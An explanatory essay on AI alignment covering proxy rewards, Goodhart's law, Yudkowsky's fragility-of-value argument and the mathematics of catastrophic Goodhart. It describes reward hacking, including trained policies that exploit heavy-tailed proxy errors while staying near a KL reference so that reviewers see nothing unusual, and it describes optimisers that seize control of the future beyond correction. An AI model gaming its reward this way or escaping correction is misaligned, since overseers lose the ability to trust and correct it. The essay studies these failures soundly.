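# Proxy failure and the fragility of human values: why alignment researchers doubt simple reward signals

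## Reward signals, proxies and what it means for a reward to be smooth

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what people intend. Much of the field's worry arises because developers cannot feed "what people want" into a computer, so they train the system to increase a number that stands for it. Proxy failure occurs when the number keeps rising but the thing it stands for does not. Schools, factories and central banks have all had versions of this problem. It matters more in alignment because of a thesis from the late 2000s, which holds that human values have many parts and that pursuing a slightly wrong account of them hard enough loses most of what people value. Evaluating that thesis requires some terms from machine learning and a little mathematics about the shapes of functions.

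### Reward, policy and return

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns by taking actions and receiving a numerical reward. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, write that the reward signal defines the agent's goal and that the policy is the agent's way of behaving at a given time. More exactly, a policy gives the probability of each available action in each situation. For a chess program, the situation is the board, the action is a move, and the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next fragment of text.

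Since most agents act many times, training aims at the total reward over the long run, which is called the return. In its usual form later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps further off counts for about 35% as much. When a language model writes an answer and gets one score for the whole of it, reward and return come to the same thing.

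The *true reward* is a function that would score outcomes exactly as the people concerned value them. Such a function may not exist, because people disagree with one another and with themselves, and nobody has one in a form that a computer can evaluate. Training instead optimises a *proxy reward*, a measurable or learned signal.

Parents want their children to understand things, to be able to use what they know, and perhaps to want to learn more. Under ordinary teaching, a test score is a fairly good proxy for some of that. Around 1970, schools in Texarkana, on the Texas–Arkansas border, hired contractors to give extra teaching to pupils who had fallen behind, and tied the contractors' pay to each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test, then argued that the agreed goal had been to raise scores on that test, which they had done.

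In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) study reward hacking, which is gaining proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal. They write r\*(x, y) for the true reward of output y in response to prompt x, and r̃(x, y) for the proxy. They call a reward misspecified whenever r̃ ranks outputs differently from r\*, and they call the difference r\* − r̃ the "proxy gap". A proxy's errors are harmful when they rank a bad answer above a good one, which a large gap does not always involve. For example, a proxy that doubled every true score would have a large gap but do no harm, because the best output would be the same under both.

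### Where today's models get their rewards

Developers of language models get reward signals mostly from human preferences, automatic checkers and written rubrics, often in combination. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, is trained to predict which answer they prefer. The standard method sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores. If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted chance that the rater prefers A is 73%. Only differences between scores are meaningful. Some developers replace the human raters with an AI judge. Wang and colleagues point out that the target then becomes a compressed version of another model's approximation of human values.

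Automatic checkers suit mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code against tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide to this stage of training, advises developers to make a task checkable whenever they can. A program gives the same answer the same score every time and uses almost no compute, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that the policy can find. The guide acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way. A checker is also still a proxy, because one that tests only the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess with invented reasoning as well as to a sound derivation.

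Rubrics are an attempt to extend the method to tasks without a right answer. Somebody writes down the criteria for a good response, another language model grades the response on each, and a program combines the grades into one number. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), this makes the method depend strongly on the quality of the grader. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts how software environments will respond to an agent. A judge model scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and some of the data also comes with a pass-or-fail program. The designers weighted the two signals nine to one in favour of the rubric, and kept the program as an anchor against reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes rubric rewards as proxy objectives, like other rewards, and distinguishes two ways they can go wrong.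 The grader may credit a response that stronger graders would reject, or the rubric may leave out something that matters.

### Goodhart's remark and Wiener's warning

Goodhart's law, the general observation about proxies, is named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the money supply. Each tended to pick the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets, according to Goodhart's later account, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018). In a paper at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia lists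 that paper as containing the first reference to the law.

The version of Goodhart's law that most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use the name for something closer to the concern in AI, where a metric helps to improve a system up to a point, after which further optimisation is useless or harmful. They divide such failures into four kinds.

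The word "law" overstates the basis for Goodhart's line, which he meant as a joke and says rested on "some limited empirical observation", with no deeper analysis behind it. It doesn't specify how quickly a measure fails or under what conditions it would remain reliable. It was also originally about people with motives. Banks and borrowers change their behaviour when a target gives them a reason to, and officials who have announced a target like to report that they hit it. A training algorithm has no such motives. If it makes a measure unreliable, it does so by searching for high scores, and how that happens needs a separate explanation.

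Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had worried about machines in particular fifteen years before Goodhart's remark. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he imagined a bottle factory running on a program for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also described a machine that learns to fight from a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of the country's survival.

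Wiener's warning applies to machines that act so quickly and irrevocably that people lack the information to intervene before the action is complete. People who use such machines must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want and not a "colorful imitation" of it. If a bottle factory's machine has the wrong purpose, an owner who inspects the warehouse every Friday and can stop the line loses only a week's bottles.

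### Optimisation pressure

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe most optimisation as a variation on one pattern, in which a function scores each option in a space and the optimiser looks for an option that scores highly. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects for high scores. The simplest way to observe this pressure and increase it gradually is to pick the best of n candidates while raising n. For example, a researcher can ask a language model for n answers to the same question, score each with the proxy, and keep the one that scores highest.

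With n = 1 there is no selection. If the n answers are independent draws and no two tie, the winner ranks on average n/(n + 1) of the way up from the bottom of everything the model might have produced. That is the 90th percentile for n = 9 and the 99th for n = 99, with no change to the model. But the proxy determines the ranking, so a larger n also creates more chances for an answer the proxy overrates to appear among the candidates and win.

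Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so there is no candidate count to use as a measure. Researchers often measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and the policy it started from. This is the average, over answers sampled from the trained policy, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and ln 1000, or about 6.9, if the trained policy always gives an answer that the starting policy gave one time in a thousand.

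Best-of-n selection can be measured on the same scale. With no ties, its KL divergence from the original model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for ten candidates and 5.9 for a thousand. Because the divergence grows much more slowly than the number of candidates, a value that looks small can reflect a lot of selection.

Developers also use the KL divergence to limit how far a policy moves from its starting point. In the standard form of training from human feedback that Wang and colleagues set out, the policy maximises the reward model's average score minus β times the divergence from a reference model. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to the reference model. The divergence measures how much behaviour has changed, not whether it has improved, so two policies equally far from the reference model can differ enormously in true reward.

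### A gentle hill, a cliff and a thin spike

Suppose each possible outcome is a point on a map, and the height of the ground there is its true reward. The damage a small mistake can do depends on how sharply the height changes between nearby points.

A function is *continuous* if its value never jumps. If we picture the value as height, this means that for any change in height, however slight, a short enough step from any point will change the height by less than that. A sheer cliff is not continuous, because a step of a millimetre at the edge can lead to a drop of a hundred metres.

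Continuity alone guarantees very little, because a continuous function can be arbitrarily steep. A needle of rock on a flat plain might be a hundred metres tall and taper evenly from a base twenty centimetres across to a point. The surface has no jumps, but a climber who aims for the tip and misses by ten centimetres horizontally ends up on the plain, a hundred metres below.

The *Lipschitz* condition supplies the missing limit. A function f is Lipschitz if there is a fixed number L such that, for any two points x and y,

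|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × (distance between x and y).

The Lipschitz constant L is an upper bound on the reward's slope. On a gentle hill with L = 2, a ten-centimetre mistake lowers your height by at most twenty centimetres. The needle also satisfies the condition, but only with L = 1,000. A claim that a reward is Lipschitz is therefore almost uninformative without the value of L.

*Concavity* is a property of a function's overall shape. A function is concave if a straight line between any two points on its surface never passes above the surface, as with an upturned bowl. In symbols, f(tx + (1 − t)y) ≥ t·f(x) + (1 − t)·f(y) for every t between 0 and 1. Any point with no higher point nearby is therefore as high as any on the surface, and a compromise halfway between two outcomes is always at least as good as the average of the two. The needle on its plain is not concave, because a line from the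 tip to the plain passes above the surface. A concave function can still be steep, as a steep roof is.

An engineer would like the true reward to resemble a gentle hill, continuous and concave with a small Lipschitz constant L. If training then lands within a distance d of the best outcome, the loss is at most L × d, so halving d halves that bound. The engineer can also learn about similar cases by testing a few, and has time to notice if the system drifts, because results get worse gradually. None of this holds near a cliff or a spike.

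The smoothness bound, L × d, has two limitations. First, someone has to choose how to measure distance, and that choice can determine whether a reward counts as smooth. "Take 10 mg" and "take 100 mg" differ by one character, so the reward changes abruptly if distance is measured in keystrokes, but it may change gradually if distance is measured in dosage. Second, the bound is useful when an optimizer ends up slightly away from the intended outcome, but a faulty proxy can cause a much larger error. If the proxy wrongly assigns a high reward to an outcome nobody has checked, the optimizer can end up so far from the intended outcome that d is enormous and the bound gives no reassurance.

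The effect of optimising a proxy therefore depends on what kind of error the proxy contains. It might be slightly off at every possible outcome, or it might be accurate on nearly all the outcomes anyone has tested and badly wrong on a few that nobody has. Engineers could fairly call either one a small error. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, describe recent attempts to formally distinguish cases where optimising a proxy serves the intended goal from cases where it harms that goal. Both that work and the older argument about human values concern whether, and under what conditions, a small error in the reward causes only a small loss.

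## The first argument that human values are complex and fragile, 2007 to 2011

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, developed the argument that a small error in a machine's goals could leave people with almost nothing they value. He set it out in blog posts from 2007 to 2009 and published a short version in the proceedings of a 2011 conference. *Value is Fragile* (2009) concludes that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it reliably inherit the details of human morals and of the standards people use to revise them. Yudkowsky wrote that this claim relied on about three quarters of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, and that summarising the whole case would take more than a day.

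### Why people want so many things

Natural selection favours only genes that leave more copies of themselves. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky asks why people don't simply want to leave as many copies of their genes as possible. His answer is that brains learned from rewards long before any animal could plan months ahead, and selection attached those rewards to events that came soon and usually led to offspring later. An animal eats apples in autumn because they taste good. It doesn't need to know that the sugar will become fat, that the fat will get it through the winter, and that it will then mate in spring.

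When brains capable of long-range planning appeared, they planned how to get the rewards that already existed. This took far less rebuilding than replacing all the rewards with one explicit goal. So natural selection, despite having a single criterion, left people with many separate desires, for sweet food, status, children, knowledge, music and sex. People now satisfy some of these desires in ways that no longer serve reproduction. For example, the pleasure of sex was a proxy for having offspring, but contraception lets people enjoy sex without conceiving.

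This history is good evidence that people have many drives, but weaker evidence that they have many values, because a person can have a drive and wish to be rid of it. Few gamblers, for example, would want an ideal description of their values to include how easily they get addicted. LessWrong's *Complexity of value*, a wiki article on the forum that hosts Yudkowsky's posts, allows that the morally relevant values might be a small, manageable subset. Defenders of the thesis reply that brains are full of accidental detail, so the burden of proof is on anyone who expects a neat summary of them. That is a reasonable presumption, though a strong enough theory of ethics could overturn it. A later *Complexity of value* article on the same site concedes that nobody can settle the question without first settling what makes a value correct.

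### The burning building

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) shows what can go wrong when someone tries to write down even one small part of what they want. Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which makes some futures more likely and others less likely. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you can't go in after her because you use a wheelchair. The device can't take instructions in English, so you show it her photograph and enter a formula that makes it less likely to reset time and try again the further she gets from the centre of the building. The building then explodes and throws her body clear, which satisfies the formula without saving her.

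The outcome satisfied the formula exactly. If you add a condition that she must be alive, a rescue that leaves her paralysed still passes, and if you also rule out paralysis, so does one that kills a neighbour. Yudkowsky concludes that the only safe genie is one that shares all the standards by which you would judge the result, because you can't predict which of them a given way of granting your wish will violate.

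The same formula becomes more dangerous as the pump applies more optimisation pressure. Suppose that without the pump your mother has a 1 in 10 chance of an ordinary rescue and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of an explosion that throws her further. If the pump erases 99% of the ordinary rescues and none of the explosions, an ordinary rescue is still a thousand times more likely than an explosion. If it lets through only one ordinary rescue in a billion, the explosion is ten thousand times more likely than an ordinary rescue.

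### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky never set out the argument as a list of premises. Put together from the posts, it runs roughly as follows.

1. People value many different things for their own sake, and no short set of rules captures them all.
2. Anyone who gives a machine a short, simple goal will therefore leave out something people value.
3. A powerful optimiser pursues the goal it has and gives no weight to anything the goal omits.
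4. Neither intelligence nor the pursuit of other goals will supply the missing values.
5. For some human values, losing just that one would make the future almost worthless.
6. Once such an optimiser controls the future, nobody can correct the mistake.

Conclusion: a future controlled by a powerful optimiser with a simple goal will very probably be almost worthless by human standards.

Newcomers resist the fourth premise most often, because they expect a sufficiently clever machine to notice that its goal is stupid. Yudkowsky's standard example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would judge any proposed change to that goal by how many paperclips would result. He gives a similar answer to people who would happily leave the future to alien minds with different values. He writes that he has no objection to a strange future,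 but that wanting a varied and surprising one is itself a human value, and a machine without that value has no reason to create such a future.

The list has a gap between premises 2 and 5. Premise 2 is that a simple goal will omit something, but premise 5 is only that certain omissions are ruinous, and Yudkowsky agrees that not every loss would be. The argument is therefore much stronger against a goal as crude as "make paperclips", which omits everything people value, than against a goal that captures nearly all of what they value but gets a few details wrong.

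In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligent machine could be made to turn out well, though not by a simple design. He recommended that the machine learn human values in detail and inherit them, and that further reflection start from those values.

### Long descriptions and breakable ones

The argument combines two theses that are easily confused. The first, complexity of value, is that only a long computer program could specify human values. LessWrong's article on the thesis uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it. As evidence that human values need a long program, the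 article cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to value for their own sake, which includes life, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation.

Fragility of value is the claim that losing even a small part of a description of human values could lead to results that most people would find unacceptable. The same article compares this to dialling a telephone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right doesn't reach someone who is 90% similar to your friend.

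Fragility and complexity are separate properties. A telephone number is very fragile, because one wrong digit makes it useless, but at ten digits it is not complex. A directory of a million unrelated numbers needs a very long description, yet it is hardly fragile, because a misprinted digit affects only callers to one subscriber. Yudkowsky's argument depends on human values being both complex and fragile, and the evolutionary account of our many desires supports only the claim that they are complex.

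Whether values break like the number depends on how they combine. Suppose a future has ten good qualities, each scored from 0 to 1. If its worth is the average of the ten scores, losing one quality completely costs at most a tenth of the maximum. If its worth is their product, a single zero makes the whole future worthless. The fragility thesis amounts to saying that at least a few human values behave like factors in a product. (An optimiser can also do worse than neglect a quality, by stripping it away to pay for the others, which theorists later turned into a theorem.)

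### Three futures with one thing missing

To support the fragility thesis, Yudkowsky describes minds that have almost all of human value and lack one part.

The first mind has no boredom. It searches for the best possible experience, finds it, and replays it everywhere it can reach until the end of time. Nobody in this future suffers, and each replay is wonderful. The future seems worthless because of an intuition that the billionth identical copy of a good moment adds little or nothing to the first. Someone who counts every happy moment in full, including repeats, would consider this future an enormous success.

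Boredom is also harder to specify than it looks. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), Yudkowsky puts it at the top of a short list of the most important human qualities, alongside sympathy and consciousness. He points out that people don't get bored with breathing and don't want to get bored with thinking. They want novelty in between, in activities that can still teach them something. Playing one level of a video game for ever is boring even if the colours of the pixels change slightly each time, but a machine told to "avoid repetition" could satisfy the instruction by changing the pixels. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that agents who inherited the full complexity of human values might still choose a simple future, so a repetitive future wouldn't prove that someone had left boredom out.

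In the case where the mind has no contact with reality, it values the feelings people most enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It feels that it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. The verdict on this case rests on the intuition that people want to do things as well as feel that they have done them. *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, another of Yudkowsky's posts, defends caring about things apart from the happiness they bring. It admits that moralists have often gone wrong by doing so, for instance by outlawing oral sex.

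This example isolates a single loss less well than the one about boredom. Yudkowsky calls the resulting future "boring and repetitive", because the mind's sense of novelty is false, so the reader is judging both the repetition and the illusion. If the illusions were endlessly varied, the future would still lack something many people care about, but it is much less obvious that it would be worth almost nothing.

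The remaining mind values everything people value except subjective experience. It fills the universe with machinery that makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. The intuition that counts against this future is that nothing matters unless it matters to someone. I suspect more people share this intuition than either of the others, since pleasure, love and the appreciation of beauty all seem to need someone to experience them. Of the three cases, Yudkowsky is least sure that this one is possible, and he says consciousness still confuses him.

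### A thousand bytes of happiness

Yudkowsky has also made a much broader claim, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes in a later essay. Yudkowsky says that if someone has an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and begins to mutate it, the value that an AI creates by following the mutated version "falls off rapidly".

The three futures can't establish this. Yudkowsky produced each one by deleting a whole value, which he chose because its loss looks terrible. Carlsmith notes that Katja Grace, another AI risk researcher, has pressed this point. A thousand bytes contain 8,000 bits, so there are 8,000 ways to flip just one, and three hand-picked deletions don't show how many of those flips would be ruinous.

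The answer also depends on how the specification encodes the values. In an ordinary program, one flipped bit might stop the program from running or change the tenth decimal place of a constant. If the specification includes enough redundancy to correct errors, a single flip has no effect. The values are the same in each case, so we can learn little about them by counting damaged bytes.

### Early objections and replies

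Many of the first objections concerned boredom. Critics argued that any capable agent has to explore, because an agent that gets stuck doing the same thing will miss better ways to reach its goals. They said that evolution gave people boredom for that reason, and that a machine that does science and builds spaceships would develop something like it without being programmed to. A commenter on the LessWrong notice of *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, the 2011 paper under another title, wrote that efficient optimisers do exhibit boredom when much of the space they are searching is unexplored.

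Yudkowsky replies that exploration eventually stops being worthwhile. Suppose an hour of the best known activity is worth 10, and an hour of searching has a 1% chance of finding an activity worth 11. With a million hours left, an hour of searching gives up 10 for an expected gain of about 10,000. With 500 hours left, the expected gain is only 5, so a pure optimiser stops searching and repeats the best activity it has found. The chance of finding an improvement also falls as the search goes on, which can end exploration much earlier. People want some novelty even when they have nothing further to gain from it.

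A machine could also keep its search for new things separate from the rest of its life. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who play the most exciting level of the most exciting game for ever while unconscious AIs look for a better one. One critic wrote that a gold-mining machine would get bored with unprofitable research but not with digging holes, which supports Yudkowsky's point. The reply succeeds against the claim that usefulness alone would produce human boredom, but human boredom may not be quite what Yudkowsky describes. The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on *In Praise of Boredom*, suggested that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and want new things mostly as signs of status.

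Other critics challenged the assumption that one optimiser takes control and nobody can stop it. One critic argued that if many minds keep competing in a changing world, only those that keep learning will stay powerful, so a universe of contented repetition is unlikely. Competition may preserve learning, but it rewards whatever helps a mind to win, and friendship, leisure or even consciousness may not help.

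Correction is a better answer than competition. A commenter on *Value is Fragile* observed that you are likely to make a mistake if you memorise a twelve-digit telephone number before writing it down, but much less likely to if you write each digit as you hear it and can ask the speaker to repeat one. Similarly, if you dial a number and a stranger answers, you can apologise and try again, so a wrong number is a serious problem only when you get a single call.

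Yudkowsky's argument assumes that people have something close to a single chance to get an optimiser's values right. He writes that if an optimiser with the wrong values takes over, there will be "nothing left to want to bring it back", where "it" refers to the values the optimiser has displaced. That would follow if the optimiser had complete control and people could no longer change its goals, but not if people could still inspect it, retrain it and switch it off, however complicated human values are.

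Other critics objected because they liked the futures that Yudkowsky called worthless. One reader of *In Praise of Boredom* saw no reason not to turn everything into "orgasmium", matter arranged to experience as much pleasure as possible, once nobody elsewhere needed help. Carlsmith reports that several of his friends endorse endless repetition of the best experience, or life in an experience machine. He asks whether, given such disagreements, value fragility would make people's values dangerous to one another.

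Yudkowsky could answer that these people would change their minds if they thought about it for long enough, but that is a prediction about human psychology and needs its own evidence. He could also say that the argument still applies to anyone who does care about novelty or reality, which is true but means that it applies to fewer people. If one person regards endless identical bliss as the best possible future and another regards it as empty, no single true reward matches both judgements, and how much is lost by leaving out boredom depends on whose judgement is used.

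## How selection magnifies errors in a proxy, 2015 to 2025

Yudkowsky's thought experiments show what a machine's goal might leave out, but not why the machine would end up in situations where the omission matters. If a goal is right about 999 outcomes in 1,000, a machine that picked outcomes at random would go wrong about one time in 1,000. A machine that picks the outcome with the highest score can be expected to go wrong more often, for a reason that auction theorists and decision analysts had already worked out.

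### The optimiser's curse

Suppose several people bid for an item worth $10 to each of them, and each bids an estimate that is as likely to be too high as too low. The winner is probably someone who guessed too high, which auction theorists call the winner's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the same thing happens when one person chooses among several options. The option with the highest estimate will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's example, three options are all worth 0, and their estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of it error. With a thousand such options, it would average about 3.2.

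Selection also favours options whose value is hard to judge. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article in Arbital's online reference on AI alignment, gives an example with five actions worth $10 each, whose estimates are typically off by $2, and five that each lose $20, whose estimates are typically off by $100. Someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a losing one about nine times in ten.

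Yudkowsky calls this effect Goodhart's Curse when it occurs in a machine whose goal is an imperfect copy of human values. If V is the true utility, U the proxy and X the error, then U = V + X. A machine that searches for high U will, without any malice, find outcomes where X is high as well as outcomes where V is high. A goal that is right for almost all outcomes could therefore still lead the machine to one of the few where it is wrong.

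It doesn't explain how much value would be lost. Arbital concedes that nobody had yet convincingly set out the exact conditions for the curse. It gives a puzzling example in which pursuing the goal also increases the proxy, even though pursuing the proxy may not achieve the goal. A machine that maximised happiness would produce more smiles than there are now, but one that maximised smiles might fill the universe with microscopic smiley faces and produce no happiness at all.

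### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds of failure help separate these cases. In their basic model, a regulator who can't observe the goal directly allows only states of the world in which some metric reaches a threshold.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the same problem as the optimiser's curse: selecting on an imperfect metric also selects for noise. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone will do better than one who picks at random, but will also get some tall people who can't play.

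In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes the world outside the range where people observed the link between metric and goal. The link may change there, or the metric may only ever have been an approximation that held within the range. Suppose an amount x of something has true utility x − x²/100, but people have seen only amounts up to 5 and use x itself as the proxy. When x is 5, the proxy is too high by only 0.25. True utility peaks at 25 when x is 50, falls to 0 when x is 100, and is −200 when x is 200.

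*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone raises the metric in a way that doesn't affect the goal. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the example of a reward model that has learned to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own aims. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

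According to Demski and Garrabrant, as optimisation grows stronger, the four tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. They warn that there may be little or no sign of extremal failure under weak optimisation. In the example above, a tester who never went beyond 5 would report that the proxy was excellent.

The blog post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that Goodhart's law wasn't originally about the regressional kind, and that any definition that includes it is very broad. The distinction matters because the fragility argument mainly needs the extremal kind, whereas noise alone may only make results less good than expected. In ordinary lives, pleasure comes mixed with company, novelty and achievement, so a goal that counted only pleasure would rank those lives tolerably well. But nobody could have checked that ranking on anything like a universe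 that replays one perfect moment forever.

### When a noisy proxy still helps

Suppose that among the available options V follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. The error X is also normal with mean 0, but has variance 4 and is independent of V. Errors are then typically twice as large as the real differences between options. The average V of options with a score of t is

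E[V | U = t] = t × Cov(U, V) / Var(U),

a formula that appears in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a 2023 blog post. The covariance of U and V is 1, because V itself is all that they share, and the variance of U is 1 + 4 = 5. A score of 10 therefore implies an expected V of 10 × 1/5 = 2. The other 8 points are error.

Anyone who took the score of 10 at face value will be badly disappointed, but has still chosen well. Only about 2% of options have a V above 2, and an option scoring 10 has about a 1% chance of being worse than average. Roughly one option in 260,000 scores this high. Someone who could see V directly and was equally selective would get a V of about 4.5. Selecting on the noisy proxy therefore yields a little under half the V that a perfect proxy would, however strict the selection becomes.

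A Bayesian can remove the disappointment by shrinking every estimate towards a typical value before comparing options. In this example, that means dividing each score by five, which corrects the forecast but doesn't change the ranking or the choice. In other cases, the correction also improves the choice. Demski and Garrabrant describe an error that is either +10 or −10 with equal probability. If V is normal with variance 1, an option scoring 11 is almost certainly worth 1, and an option scoring −7.5 is almost certainly worth 2.5, so the correction favours the second option. However, the correction depends on knowing how values and errors are distributed. Arbital points out that if the assumed distributions contain a large flaw, a wide enough search is likely to find and exploit it.

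### Heavy tails

This reassuring result depends on how quickly extreme values become rare in a normal distribution. Of the options at least four standard deviations above average, fewer than 1% are at least five above it. A total of 10 is therefore much more likely to come from a fairly high V and a fairly high X than from an extreme value of either one alone.

A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x³. About half of the errors above 4 are also above 5, and 97% of those above 100 are also above 101. The larger an error already is, the more likely it is to be at least one point larger, whereas the opposite is still true of V. If V stays normal with variance 1 and a selector keeps every option that reaches a given score,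 the averages are as follows.

| Minimum proxy score | Average V, normal error | Average V, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.03 |

The heavy-tailed error has the smaller variance, 0.75 compared with 4. The proxy with this error is better under light selection, and someone testing both proxies on ordinary options would choose it.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Suppose V and X are independent and V has a finite average. If X has a heavy tail that is sufficiently heavier than V's, the average V of the options that pass the threshold returns to its value without selection as the threshold rises. If the tail of X instead shrinks faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, this average rises without limit.

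The authors call the first outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, where the work began, objected that a return to the starting point isn't catastrophic, and that a company might take the theorem as permission to proceed at full speed. The authors replied that they meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model completely losing one skill while learning another. They agreed that nothing worse than this return can happen under their assumptions. If the error is independent of V, a higher V always makes it easier to reach the threshold, so selection can't push the average V below where it started. But they added that the starting point may itself be bad, because a very capable system that acts more or less at random could do enormous damage.

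That reply relies on an assumption about capable systems that isn't part of the theorem. Independent error can waste all the optimisation effort, but it can't by itself produce the loss that the fragility thesis predicts.

### Why a KL penalty does not prevent it

Developers penalise KL divergence from the starting policy to try to keep the trained policy where the reward model is reliable. Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail completely. If the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the starting policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

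Suppose the starting policy's reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³. A new policy behaves the same way, except that one in 100,000 of its answers has a reward above a million, instead of one in a billion billion. Those rare answers add about 15 to the average reward. The new policy's divergence from the starting policy is about 0.0003, compared with 1.4 for picking the best of ten candidates. If one in 100 million answers instead has a reward above a billion, the average still rises by about 15, and the divergence falls below a millionth.

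If V has a light tail, a divergence this small leaves the average V almost unchanged, so nearly all of the gain is error. This proof doesn't require V and X to be independent. As *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* points out, such a policy behaves exactly like the original nearly all the time, so a person who read a few thousand of its answers would probably see nothing unusual.

The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely grow together, in which case V might still improve.

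### Useless or harmful

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines whether a higher score still goes with a higher true value, V, among the options a selector has already kept. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it the weak form of Goodhart's law when this correlation fades to zero, which makes further selection useless, and the strong form when the correlation becomes negative, which makes further selection harmful.

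The weak form occurs when V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential. Average V rises at first and then stays flat. Exponential errors are memoryless, meaning that if an error is known to exceed some size, the expected excess is the same whatever that size is. Beyond a certain point, a higher score therefore gives no more information about V. With normal errors, the correlation also goes to zero, but extremely slowly.

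The strong form appears when the error follows a power law, as in the heavy-tailed column of the table. An option with a low V needs a larger error to reach the threshold, and power-law errors that exceed a higher minimum tend to exceed it by more. The highest scores therefore belong disproportionately to options with low V. "Harm" here means doing worse than if selection had stopped sooner. The average V falls back towards the unselected average, but not below it.

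For errors of this kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for how strictly to select. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, it may be counterproductive to select more strictly than roughly the top half. At 0.99 the limit is about the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures, which would rule out almost every exam and job interview, assume that V has a fixed maximum. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave V a power-law tail too, thinner than the error's, the harm in their numerical example didn't begin until the selector was keeping about one option in four million.

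### When the error depends on the value

The threshold results assume that the size of the error is independent of V. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* found this implausible. A smart expert can ordinarily judge a research proposal well, but not one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The resulting error wouldn't look like independent noise, because it would occur only in proposals of that kind.

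Kwa and colleagues show that a small change can overturn the reassuring result. For example, V can stay normal with variance 1, while the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4, as before, only for options whose V lies between −1 and 1. For every other option, the proxy is perfect. At every value of V, this proxy is still unbiased and at least as accurate as the old one.

With the old proxy, a score of 10 implied an expected V of 2. With the new one it implies about 0.56. An option that is really worth 10 would also score 10, but such options are so rare that a mediocre option with a huge error is far more likely. As the score rises, the expected V approaches 1 and never exceeds it, whereas with the old proxy it grew without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It is in fact 1, because among the options that can have errors, those nearest 1 need the smallest error to reach a high score.)

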